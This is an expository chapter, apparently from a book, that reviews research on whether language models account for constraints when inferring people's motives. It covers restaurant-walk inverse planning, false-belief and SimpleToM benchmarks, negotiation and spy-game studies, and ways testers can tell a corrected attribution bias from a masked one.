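Any recent language model can explain that nobody can eat at a closed restaurant, but it may not use this fact when someone asks what a diner wanted. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham tested this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, using text versions of the lunch-truck scenes from the previous section. Their main observer was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It largely ignored the closure when they asked it directly, but its answers to a series of smaller questions were good enough for a simple program to infer the right preference.

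### The closed Japanese restaurant

In the main scene, an agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant until it can see that a Japanese one is closed. It then turns back and eats Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that the agent likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. It passed up Chinese food to look for Japanese, and it chose Chinese over Mexican once Japanese was unavailable.

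GPT-4o had all the facts it needed. Its instructions described the rooms, the paths between them and which restaurants are visible from where. They also stated that restaurants are occasionally closed and that nobody can eat at a closed one. At each step, GPT-4o received the agent's location and whether the restaurants in view were open.

The observer had to divide its belief among 20 hypotheses that GPT-4o had written beforehand about the agent's tastes, starting with 5% on each. As a control, Gelpí and colleagues used the same walk with the Japanese restaurant open. An agent that reaches an open Japanese restaurant and then goes back for Chinese food shows no clear ranking of the two. Three of the hypotheses fit this walk best: the agent chooses at random, its choice between Chinese and Japanese food depends on its plans after lunch, or it isn't picky and takes whatever is convenient.

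The table shows the share of belief each method assigned to the best explanation, averaged over ten runs. It does not show how often each method answered correctly.

| Method | Japanese closed: belief in the correct order | Japanese open: belief in the three best hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal belief in all 20 hypotheses | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
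| ReAct (repeated rounds of reasoning) | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion (reviews its own answers) | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Hybrid method | 48.4% | 41.8% |

(The paper describes the step-by-step prompt in two ways, as a general instruction to reason in steps and as a single prompt that lists all the steps of the hybrid method.)

When GPT-4o answered directly, it put the correct order of preferences at 5% before watching the agent, and its answer got worse afterward. ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, which it finally ate, even though it had walked past the Chinese restaurant to look for something else.

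The control gives the clearest evidence of neglect. The two scenes differ only in whether the Japanese restaurant is open, so any change in the answer shows how much the observer used that fact. When asked directly, GPT-4o assigned a probability of 1.2% to the order Japanese, Chinese, Mexican with the restaurant closed and 1.9% with it open. The difference is tiny, and the probability should have been higher with the restaurant closed. With the hybrid method, it was 48.4% with the restaurant closed and 0.3% with it open.

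### How the hybrid method works

The hybrid method is inverse planning with a language model supplying the probabilities. The model only predicts what an agent with known tastes would do, and is never used to infer directly what the agent wants.

At each step, the language model receives the agent's position and what the agent can see. It takes one hypothesis at a time, such as "prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican", and gives a probability to each move the agent could make. The program rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. After the agent moves, the program updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule and carries them forward to the next step.

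A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the closure affects the calculation. Suppose there are four hypotheses, each equally likely at the start, and the only choices that matter are walking past the Chinese restaurant and turning back after seeing the Japanese one.

| Hypothesis | Chance of walking past Chinese | Chance of turning back if Japanese is closed | Chance of turning back if Japanese is open | Final belief if closed | Final belief if open |
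|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Japanese, then Mexican, then Chinese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Chinese first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The closure changes only the probability that an agent with the correct order of tastes turns back. If the language model raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, turning back no longer counts as evidence against a taste for Japanese food. An observer that ignores the closure keeps it at 0.1 and reaches the beliefs in the last column.

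The hybrid observer's beliefs also changed most at the right time, the step after the agent could first see whether the Japanese restaurant was open.

The 48.4% share is not a score out of 100, because even a perfect reasoner might have spread its belief across several of the 20 hypotheses, some of which overlap with the one counted as correct. The agent followed a script, not a reward function, and the researchers chose the hypothesis that they thought explained its walk best. To judge how close the answers were to the right ones, Gelpí and colleagues needed an ideal observer, which they added in their next study.

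### Where the reasoning fails

The second study used a fixed list of hypotheses and ten walks, which differed in which restaurants were open and where the agent went. In the ideal observer's model, the agent expects each restaurant to be open with probability 0.95 and heads for its favorite, apart from a 1% chance of a random move. Gelpí and colleagues compared seven language models with the ideal observer, varying how much of the inference each model had to do. The table shows the correlation between each model's beliefs and the ideal observer's, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

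| Language model | Asked directly | Told to think step by step | All the method's steps in one prompt | Separate steps, model does the updating | Separate steps, program does the updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 | not run | not run | not run | −0.06 | 0.68 |
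| Mixtral | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | −0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o did slightly better when it applied Bayes' rule itself than when the program did, so its trouble was not arithmetic. It improved when it had to consider each hypothesis separately and work out what an agent with those tastes would do. A general instruction to think step by step made almost no difference. GPT-4o therefore resembles the distracted observers of the silent film, who knew the relevant fact but did not allow for it.

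Weaker models also failed to update their beliefs correctly. Gemma 2 gave useful probabilities for the agent's moves, but its beliefs were unrelated to the right answer until a program did the calculation instead.

A correlation can be high even when a model's beliefs are some way from the ideal observer's, because it ignores their overall scale. Gelpí and colleagues also measured the distance between the two sets of beliefs, where 0 means that they are identical. For GPT-4o, the hybrid method cut this distance from 0.112 to 0.015. For LLaMA 3-8B, the smallest of the seven models, it cut the distance only from 0.140 to 0.105, which is about as far off as GPT-4o was when it answered directly. The hybrid method's accuracy is limited by how well the model predicts what people would do.

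The method also did poorly when the constraint was a false belief. In MMToM-QA, the household benchmark from the previous section, it raised GPT-4's score on the goal questions from 34.0% to 67.5%, while people scored 74.0%. On the questions where the person was mistaken about where things were, it raised the score only from 42.7% to 46.6%, while people scored 76.7%.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the figures are poor evidence of how a model from 2026 would answer. The method of comparison should stay useful longer, because any model can be given the same walk twice, once with the restaurant open and once with it closed.

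### When nobody supplies the options

In the restaurant task, the researchers list every move the agent could make, but an observer in ordinary life has to think of the alternatives itself. Gelpí and colleagues tested a version of this situation with a simulated office worker, played by Gemma 2, whose favorite foods included Thai and Indian. A colleague who is planning a surprise party watches the worker choose lunch on four occasions. The worker picks Thai food once. On the other three occasions, a constraint limits the choice: few options are available, the two are in a small town with only fast food and donuts, or the worker feels sick and needs something plain.

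The observer was GPT-4o, which again wrote 20 hypotheses. Before each lunch, it also proposed six things the worker might do and estimated how likely each was under every hypothesis. The worker's actual choice might not match any of the six, so the program weighted each one by how similar its wording was to that of the actual choice.

When asked directly, GPT-4o assigned a total of 62% probability to three hypotheses about cheap, simple or comforting food, and less than 5% to Thai and Indian combined. It had treated the forced choices as preferences. The hybrid method assigned about 37% to Thai and Indian.

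The researchers knew the worker's tastes, so this test has a ground truth. But it involved only one worker, and part of the success may be luck. The observer gave Indian food a share of 18.5%, compared with 18.9% for Thai and 14.5% for Mexican, although the worker never ate Indian food and none of the scenes mentioned it. The observer was right to discount the fast food and the plain meals, but the behavior gave little reason to single out Indian food.

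*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) treats proposing alternatives as a separate problem, whereas standard tests of inverse planning supply the options. One language-model component proposes alternatives that suit the scene, the action and the question, and a separate component evaluates them. A tester can then check whether the observer proposes options the agent never had, as in the peanut example.

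### Questionnaires with no true motive

Most tests of attribution bias in language models do not use a simulated agent. They describe an event, offer several explanations and record which one the model picks. Because the event has no known true cause, a tester cannot check whether the answer is correct, but can check whether it changes for a bad reason.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error. For this bias, each model read about a manager's controversial action and chose between an explanation based on character and one based on circumstances. In one version the model was told that it had performed the action itself, and in the other it was an onlooker. The score was highest when the model blamed circumstances for its own action and character for someone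 else's. GPT-4o scored 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, where random answers average zero.

This item measures only a double standard, which is one part of attribution bias. A model would score zero if it always gave the correct explanation, but also if it attributed the action to character in both versions, even when circumstances had forced the action every time. A positive score shows that the model's answer depends on who acted, since nothing else in the story changes.

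Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, applied the same logic to social groups. They wrote 400 templates about success and failure in ten areas of life, such as winning a mathematics competition or failing a programming class, and filled them with names that suggest different genders, races, religions and nationalities. The model chose among effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The score is

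d = (P(effort) + P(ability)) − (P(difficulty) + P(luck)),

where P is the probability the model gives to each explanation. Suppose a model gives effort 0.5, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1 for one winner, so that d is 0.4. If it gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for a winner with a different name, d falls to zero, and the second winner gets less personal credit for the same result.

Raj and colleagues tested three main models and found differences between groups in all of them, with the largest gaps between men and women. Aya-Expanse-8B favored difficulty and luck as explanations, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort. These overall leanings are not errors in themselves, because winning a national competition is good evidence of ability and an ideal observer would give the winner a good deal of credit. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that no explanation in their test is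 known to be correct, and that their prompts leave out circumstances a human judge would want to know.

The four explanations also omit many of the constraints that matter in motive inference. Raj and colleagues give the example of Mary, who did not receive an award at a mathematics competition because she never entered it. A model limited to the four explanations could not give this as the reason.

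### Kinder motives than people give

Questionnaires given to recent models show that they tend to assume good motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment nobody received. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the doctor's moral character in these four cases much as people did.

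However, the models and people did not attribute the same motives. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more concerned for others than one who kept quiet, and as somewhat more eager to harm the colleague (0.66 points higher on a six-point scale). Every model rated the reporting doctor as more concerned for others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and none showed as large an increase in its hostility rating as people did. A tester who compared only the moral verdicts would have missed these differences.

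*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) repeated the test with four newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four rated the reporting doctor 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did on concern for others, and lower on self-interest and hostility.

It is unclear whether people or the newer models are right about the doctor's motive, because the doctor is fictional and has no motive beyond what readers supply. People may be too suspicious. The story also never changes what the doctor was able to do, so it cannot show whether the models neglect constraints. It does show that a model's agreement with people on one judgment is weak evidence that it agrees with them about motives.

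Wu and Shi came closer to a known answer by adding a motive to a similar story about an insurance employee. They asked Gemma 4 12B, an open model, to complete a sentence about why the employee had acted. At most 1% of its answers mentioned a wish to harm colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When an added sentence gave the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, the share was between 0% and 7%. The model can therefore attribute malice when the story gives a reason for it, but rarely does so otherwise.

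Wu and Shi also examined whether Gemma's internal activity showed suspicions that its ratings did not. They trained a simple detector, called a linear probe, to recognize each motive in that activity, using short texts that stated why someone had acted. They compared the probe's reading with the model's rating at the moment it answered. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. When the doctor reported the fraud to the hospital, hostility was low both internally (0.10) and in the rating (−0.02), so the probe found no sign of hidden suspicion. Concern for others was only 0.05 internally but 0.79 in the rating. Gemma's ratings of good motives were thus well above the probe's readings. The Claude models gave similar ratings, but Wu and Shi could not examine those models' internal activity.

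### Inferring preferences from bids

In a simulated negotiation, the tester gives each negotiator private preferences, which the observer has to infer from the negotiator's offers. The tester can then check the observer's answer against the true preferences. Deadlines provide a natural constraint. A negotiator facing one will eventually offer things it does not want, so an observer that assumes every offer reflects a preference will mistake concessions made under pressure for things the negotiator wants.

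Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, gave eight language models the offers from 60 simulated negotiations on subjects such as buying a car or planning a holiday. The value of an offer to a negotiator is

U(offer) = Σ Wᵢ · Vᵢ(offer),

where Wᵢ is the importance of issue i and Vᵢ is how much the negotiator likes what the offer proposes on that issue. Suppose a traveler asks three times for a hotel in Paris and then, close to the deadline, proposes a hostel in Paris. The last offer does not show a taste for hostels. It suggests that Paris matters more to the traveler than the hotel, because the traveler gave up the hotel first.

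Kuru and colleagues used the inferred preferences to rank every possible deal and compared that ranking with the negotiator's true one. They also tested an older counting method, which gives an issue more weight each time the negotiator leaves it unchanged, with early offers counting more than late ones.

They report that language models did better than the older methods in most settings. Averaged over all five settings, however, the counting method had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the truth, compared with 0.76 for the best language model, O4 Mini. This is largely due to one setting with sharply opposed interests, where the counting method reached 0.90 and the language models between 0.58 and 0.85. In the other four, O4 Mini was slightly ahead. Some language models were clearly better at estimating how much each deal was worth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average error was 0.17 on a scale from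 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the counting method.

These results do not show that the models inferred the effect of the deadline themselves, because the prompt included an explanation of it. According to the prompt, early offers reflect the negotiator's real preferences, later offers are concessions, and an issue on which the offers rarely change is important. The simulated negotiators broadly behaved this way. A harder test would remove the explanation or include negotiators that open with a bluff.

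*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) divides the work much as the restaurant study did. Six simulated parties negotiate over a sports facility, making offers and explaining them in words. GPT-4.1 records the topic of each remark and whether the speaker is for or against it. A program then combines these records with the offers using Bayes' rule, assuming that each party gradually lowers its demands. The average squared error in the inferred preferences was 159, compared with 189 when the program used only the offers and 163 when GPT-4.1 estimated the preferences directly.

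The advantage over direct estimation is small and uneven. The combined method was more accurate for three of the five parties, but its error for the environmental group was 201, compared with 129 for direct estimation. Konishi and colleagues also assume that what the parties say is broadly true. In real negotiations, people often exaggerate how much they care about something so they can trade it away later, and this observer would count the exaggeration as a real preference.

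An observer may also know what another agent wants and gain nothing from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language models bargaining over a car what the other side cared about most. The models described these priorities accurately in their reasoning. But when only the seller had this information, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one, because the seller tended to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return.

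### Finding the spy

*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer hidden roles in a word game. Five of the six players receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". Nobody is told who the spy is, so even the spy has to work it out. The players describe their words in turn without lying, then vote to remove a suspect. The spy wins by surviving until two players remain or by causing repeated tied votes.

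Quan and colleagues built three kinds of player. A basic player describes and votes without a separate step for inferring roles. An attributional player first judges who the spy is, including whether it might be the spy itself, then acts on that judgment. The most elaborate player also uses a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether the others' descriptions fit its own word. Four language models, including GPT-4o, each played as all three kinds.

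In a tournament between the three kinds of player, each played 240 games as the spy. The basic player won 23 of them (9.6%), the attributional player 33 (13.8%) and the player with the theorem prover 41 (17.1%). The difference between the basic player and the player with the theorem prover is probably real, but the smaller differences of eight and ten wins could easily be due to chance.

Although the true roles are known, neither main measure directly shows whether a player identified them. A spy can win because the other players reason badly. The study's "attributional score" is higher when a player's descriptions resemble the majority's word and the other players' descriptions, so it measures how well the player blends in. A simpler measure would be how often each player correctly named the spy before voting.

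The game also reduces an intention to which of two words a player holds, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge. Every player wants to be taken for one of the majority, so a description sounds odd because of the word the player was dealt rather than a difference in goals. An observer can therefore find the spy without separating a goal from a constraint, the step GPT-4o missed when the restaurant was closed.

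## How can a tester tell a corrected bias from a masked one?

Suppose an observer ignores restaurant closures but starts out 90% sure that the agent prefers Japanese food. It then sees the agent eat Chinese. As in the earlier example, the agent picks its favorite nine times in ten when both restaurants are open, and half of all agents prefer each cuisine. The observer calculates

P(prefers Chinese) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

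If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the right answer is 0.5. The observer reaches it by overlooking the closure and misjudging what agents usually like, two errors that cancel out. If both restaurants are open, the observer does the same calculation and answers 0.5 again, but the right answer is 0.9. A tester who used only streets with a closed restaurant would conclude that the observer allows for closures perfectly.

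A bias is masked when the observer gives right answers on the test but still neglects the constraint. A corrected observer uses the constraint in its inference, so its answers stay right when the situation changes. Developers can mask a bias by accident. If they notice that an observer reads too much into where an agent eats dinner when streets are closed, and adjust it until those answers are right, they may only have changed its starting assumptions.

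### What hides a bias, and what exposes it

Cancelling errors are one of several ways in which an observer can pass a test without having improved.

| What masks the bias | Example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that cancel out | The observer ignores closures but expects most agents to prefer Japanese food | Cross goals with constraints: use agents with each preference, on streets with and without a closure |
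| A prompt that points to the constraint | The instructions tell the observer to check whether anything was closed | Add an irrelevant constraint, such as a closed bookshop, that should change nothing |
| Test agents from the same family as the training agents | Every agent in both sets faces a closed restaurant | Use a new kind of constraint, such as a fully booked restaurant |
| A plausible motive attached to an accurate prediction | The observer correctly predicts another Chinese dinner and adds that the agent loves dumplings | Edit the situation, for example by reopening the Japanese restaurant, and check whether the motive still predicts the behavior |

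The tester has to vary the goals as well as the constraints. If every agent on a closed street preferred Japanese food, an observer could learn to treat closures as a sign of that taste. It would do well on the test without having learned that a closure removes an option.

The next table shows how five observers would answer after seeing the agent eat Chinese food. Each number is the probability the observer assigns to the agent preferring Chinese food.

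| Observer | Both restaurants open | Japanese restaurant closed | Only the bookshop closed | Japanese restaurant fully booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ignores constraints, starts with even odds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ignores constraints, starts 90% sure of Japanese | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answers 0.5 whenever the story mentions a closure | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
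| Allows for closed restaurants but nothing else | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last two observers match the ideal one when the tester only opens and closes the Japanese restaurant. The bookshop case identifies the observer that reacts to the word "closed". The full-booking case shows that the last observer has corrected its bias for only one kind of constraint.

The negotiation prompt discussed earlier, which explained how deadlines affect offers, may have masked a bias, since nobody checked how the models responded to an irrelevant deadline. ToMnet-G's success on solid walls, which disappeared when its training left them out, is a clear case of testing a system within the family it was trained on.

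### Editing a familiar story

Language models were probably trained on many versions of the classic false-belief test about a moved object, so a model can answer correctly by recognizing the story. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made small edits that changed the right answers, and GPT-3 got the edited stories wrong. Those edits are now public, so in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles and used them to test newer models, most of which reason at length before answering.

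Each of the seven kinds of edit had two questions. The models did well on five kinds, where Claude earned all 10 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. On the other two, every model failed completely except GPT-5, which earned half marks on one.

In one of the failed stories, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves for school, and Lin then moves it to the top of a suitcase. Because the flower isn't hidden inside the suitcase, Adu should see it on coming home. Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This reverses the usual attribution bias, because Claude explained Adu's behavior by a constraint that the edit had removed.

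De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail on these stories because the edit is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar evidence that many errors on edited stories come from gaps in a model's knowledge of the physical world. A model that has only read about transparent bags may not realize that people can see what is inside them, and stating this explicitly fixes many of the errors.

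A tester can therefore add a sentence spelling out the physical facts to find out where an error comes from. But the added sentence also draws attention to the constraint, which is another way to mask a bias. To separate the two effects, the tester needs a control with an equally prominent sentence that changes nothing, like the one about moving an armchair in Wu and Shi's experiment.

### Do a model's inferences follow from its own predictions?

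An observer that uses a constraint properly should use it both to predict behavior and to infer motives from behavior. If it expects people to avoid long walks, it should predict that they will often settle for whatever is close, and it should infer little about their tastes when they do. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behavior, from associative theory of mind, which only maps cues about mental states to likely behavior. An associative observer may predict behavior well and still be unable to infer the motives behind it.

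Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o for this kind of consistency in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. In their main task, ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character cannot see inside either container but has beliefs about what each one holds, and likes at least one of the fruits. The constraints are the distance and the character's possibly false beliefs.

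Muchovej and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to predict which container the character would open for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents. They used the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word as a measure of its confidence in each action. They then reversed the task, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking it to infer the character's tastes, beliefs or both.

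Suppose the character believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, and walks to the basket. Suppose also that GPT-4o had given this walk these invented probabilities: 0.95 if the character likes only apples, 0.05 if only oranges, and 0.10 if both. If all three tastes are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 + 0.10), or 0.86, that the character likes only apples. If GPT-4o is consistent, it should give about the same probability when asked directly.

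This method compares GPT-4o's answers only with its own predictions, so it needs no human judgments and no assumption that the model reasons as people do. Muchovej and colleagues measured the correlation between GPT-4o's direct answers and those calculated from its predictions. They also used a more generous "validity" score, which counts an inference as consistent if GPT-4o would have predicted the observed action from it. They repeated everything in MovieWorld, a parallel task set at a film festival, where the containers become films starting in 5 or 90 minutes and the fruits become action and romance.

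The correlations below come from *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work. The ContainerWorld validity scores come from a draft of *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

| What GPT-4o inferred | Correlation, ContainerWorld | Correlation, MovieWorld | Validity, ContainerWorld | Validity, MovieWorld |
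|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | Not positive | 0.57 | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Beliefs | Not positive | 0.03 | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Both together | Not positive | 0.13 | 55.6% | 88.9% |

Every question came in two versions, one for each action, so an observer that gave the same answer whatever the character did would score 50% on validity. This makes the validity scores less impressive than they look. GPT-4o's 57.6% for desires in ContainerWorld, for example, is only 7.6 points above that baseline.

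A perfect score for desires may also have been impossible. If the character believes that the nearby box holds both fruits, no combination of desires explains a walk to the basket. The joint questions are fairer because GPT-4o could choose both the beliefs and the desires. It gave a consistent explanation for 10 of the 18 in ContainerWorld and 16 of the 18 in MovieWorld.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. That fits the ContainerWorld results, but it is too strong for desires in MovieWorld, where both measures show a moderate connection.

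A tester should look at the individual predictions as well as overall agreement. In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o agreed 87% of the time with a simple model of human reasoning, in which the character crosses the room to the basket only if it seems to hold something they like and the box seems not to. But always predicting the box would have produced 85% agreement. The figures in the draft imply that GPT-4o correctly sent the character to the basket in 34 of the 36 situations that called for it, and wrongly did so in 29 others. It had learned something about when people cross the room, but it predicted crossing too often.

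MovieWorld also works as a test with a new kind of constraint, since waiting replaces walking. GPT-4o's agreement with the human-like model fell to 60%. Its predictions in the two worlds correlated at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.18 for its inferences about desires, but 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs.

Some of this drop may be reasonable, because the two worlds are not quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance cannot skip the romance in an action-romance film. Waiting for a pure action film might make sense, even though the human-like model counts it as a mistake.

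An observer's predictions and inferences can be consistent with each other and still biased. For example, it could predict that people who like Japanese food will eat at the Japanese restaurant even when it is closed, and then infer from a Chinese dinner that the agent prefers Chinese food. The inference follows from the prediction, but both ignore the closure, so the tester still has to compare the predictions with what the agent does. In the restaurant study, by contrast, GPT-4o was inconsistent, allowing for the closure in its predictions but not in its direct answers.

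Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Their method also needs the model's probabilities for individual words, which some companies do not release. A tester without these probabilities could ask each question many times and count the answers.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A model may identify a constraint but fail to use it in a later step. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measures this gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of chips contains mold, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about each story. For this one, they are whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, after the model is told that she paid, whether paying was reasonable.

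The mold is a constraint hidden from the agent, since Mary cannot see inside the can. A model that labels her purchase unreasonable blames her for something the situation prevented her from knowing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is the character aware? | What will the character do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
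| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A tester who asked only the first question would have concluded that all six models understood Mary's situation. Scores of 10% or 15% on the last question are too low to come from guessing, so these models made a systematic error. They apparently judged the characters by what the reader knew. In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. When asked to think step by step, it reasoned carefully about the danger of snakes and gave the same wrong answer.

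Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap with prompts. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped little, but reminding the model of its own answer to the first question helped much more. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behavior and from 15.3% to 42.2% on judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.9% on behavior and 84.1% on judgment, while Llama-3.1-405B reached 89.5% on behavior but only 25.8% on judgment.

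The reminder adds no new facts about the story, so these gains show that the model had failed to use information it already had. But as Gu and colleagues note, the reminder also signals that Mary's awareness might be relevant. A tester who scored Claude only with the reminder would think the bias was nearly corrected, even though Claude still misjudged three quarters of the characters without the reminder.

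The benchmark has its own weakness. The character is unaware in every story, so the right answers are always that the character does not know, will act as if nothing were wrong, and is behaving reasonably. A model trained to assume ignorance would get a perfect score, but it would also label a shopper's behavior reasonable when the shopper had noticed the mold and bought the chips to serve to someone else.

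To fix this, each story needs a matching version in which the character knows the hidden fact, for example because the can has a clear lid. The same set could include irrelevant gaps in knowledge, such as Mary not knowing which factory made the can. For every story, Gu and colleagues already wrote what an aware character would likely do, but they used it only as the wrong answer.

### The same verdict for different motives

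Wu and Dreher's study of the doctor and the fraudulent bills compared the five models with two groups of people, of 125 and 742. The models' average character ratings correlated with the smaller group's at 0.90 to 0.95. The table shows how that group's ratings and the models' ratings changed, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| Who gave the ratings | Moral character | Concern for others | Hostility |
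|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

Averaged over all conditions, the models rated the doctor higher than people did on concern for others (by 1.13 points) and sense of duty (by 0.70), but lower on self-interest (by 0.91) and hostility (by 1.07).

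Even the agreement on character is weaker than it looks from the correlations, because each correlation compares only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92, yet it gave almost the same character rating to a doctor who kept quiet (4.09) as to one who went to a newspaper (4.08).

Wu and Dreher also found that people who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to rate the doctor's character lower, and that this link was weaker in four of the five models. The models' judgments of character may depend less on the motives they attribute than people's do. However, many of the models' ratings were close to the top of the scale, which can make such a link look weaker than it is.

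Human ratings are not ground truth, so these differences cannot show who is right about the doctor. A tester could find out by simulating a doctor and specifying both the motive and the constraint. The doctor could act from concern or a grudge, and hospital rules could require a report or leave it optional. The observer should infer much less about motive from a required report than from an optional one. Wu and Shi added a grudge as a motive but did not vary what the employee was free to do.

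### Testing a claim to have removed the bias

Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, report that they used prompts alone to reduce social-attribution bias, which they define as relying unevenly on personal and situational causes. In separate tasks, three small open models, Llama3, Mistral and Gemma, classified tweets posted during disasters by the writer's intent, such as asking for help or offering it, and by theme, such as damaged infrastructure or volunteering.

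One tweet addressed anyone whose horses needed shelter from a wildfire and included a link. When prompted to think step by step, Llama3 classified it as a request for help. Salemi and colleagues then had the model write down the user's goal and added this to the next prompt as a hint. This time, Llama3 described the writer as pointing horse owners to shelter and classified the tweet as an offer. For the theme task, the hint was a summary of the tweet.

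The hints improved the classifications. When Llama3 classified the intent of tweets about two California wildfires, its macro-F1 score, which gives each category equal weight, rose from 80.8 to 88.7 out of 100 for one fire and from 82.5 to 86.2 for the other. Mistral's scores for classifying theme rose by one or two points. Simply telling a model to remove bias from its answer had little or no consistent effect.

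Salemi and colleagues treat the higher scores as evidence of less bias, but their design cannot distinguish less bias from better reading. They tested the goal hint only on the intent task and the summary only on the theme task. Testing each hint on both tasks would have shown whether it corrects a particular neglect or any extra step of interpretation helps. They also did not test an irrelevant hint of similar length, such as a note on the tweet's style.

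The method carried over to other disasters, and in other languages it beat both alternatives in 8 of 12 comparisons. The gain is therefore not confined to one event, but a new disaster or language does not place a new kind of constraint on the writer. Salemi and colleagues also did not edit the tweets to change the writer's situation and check whether the inferred goal changed with it.

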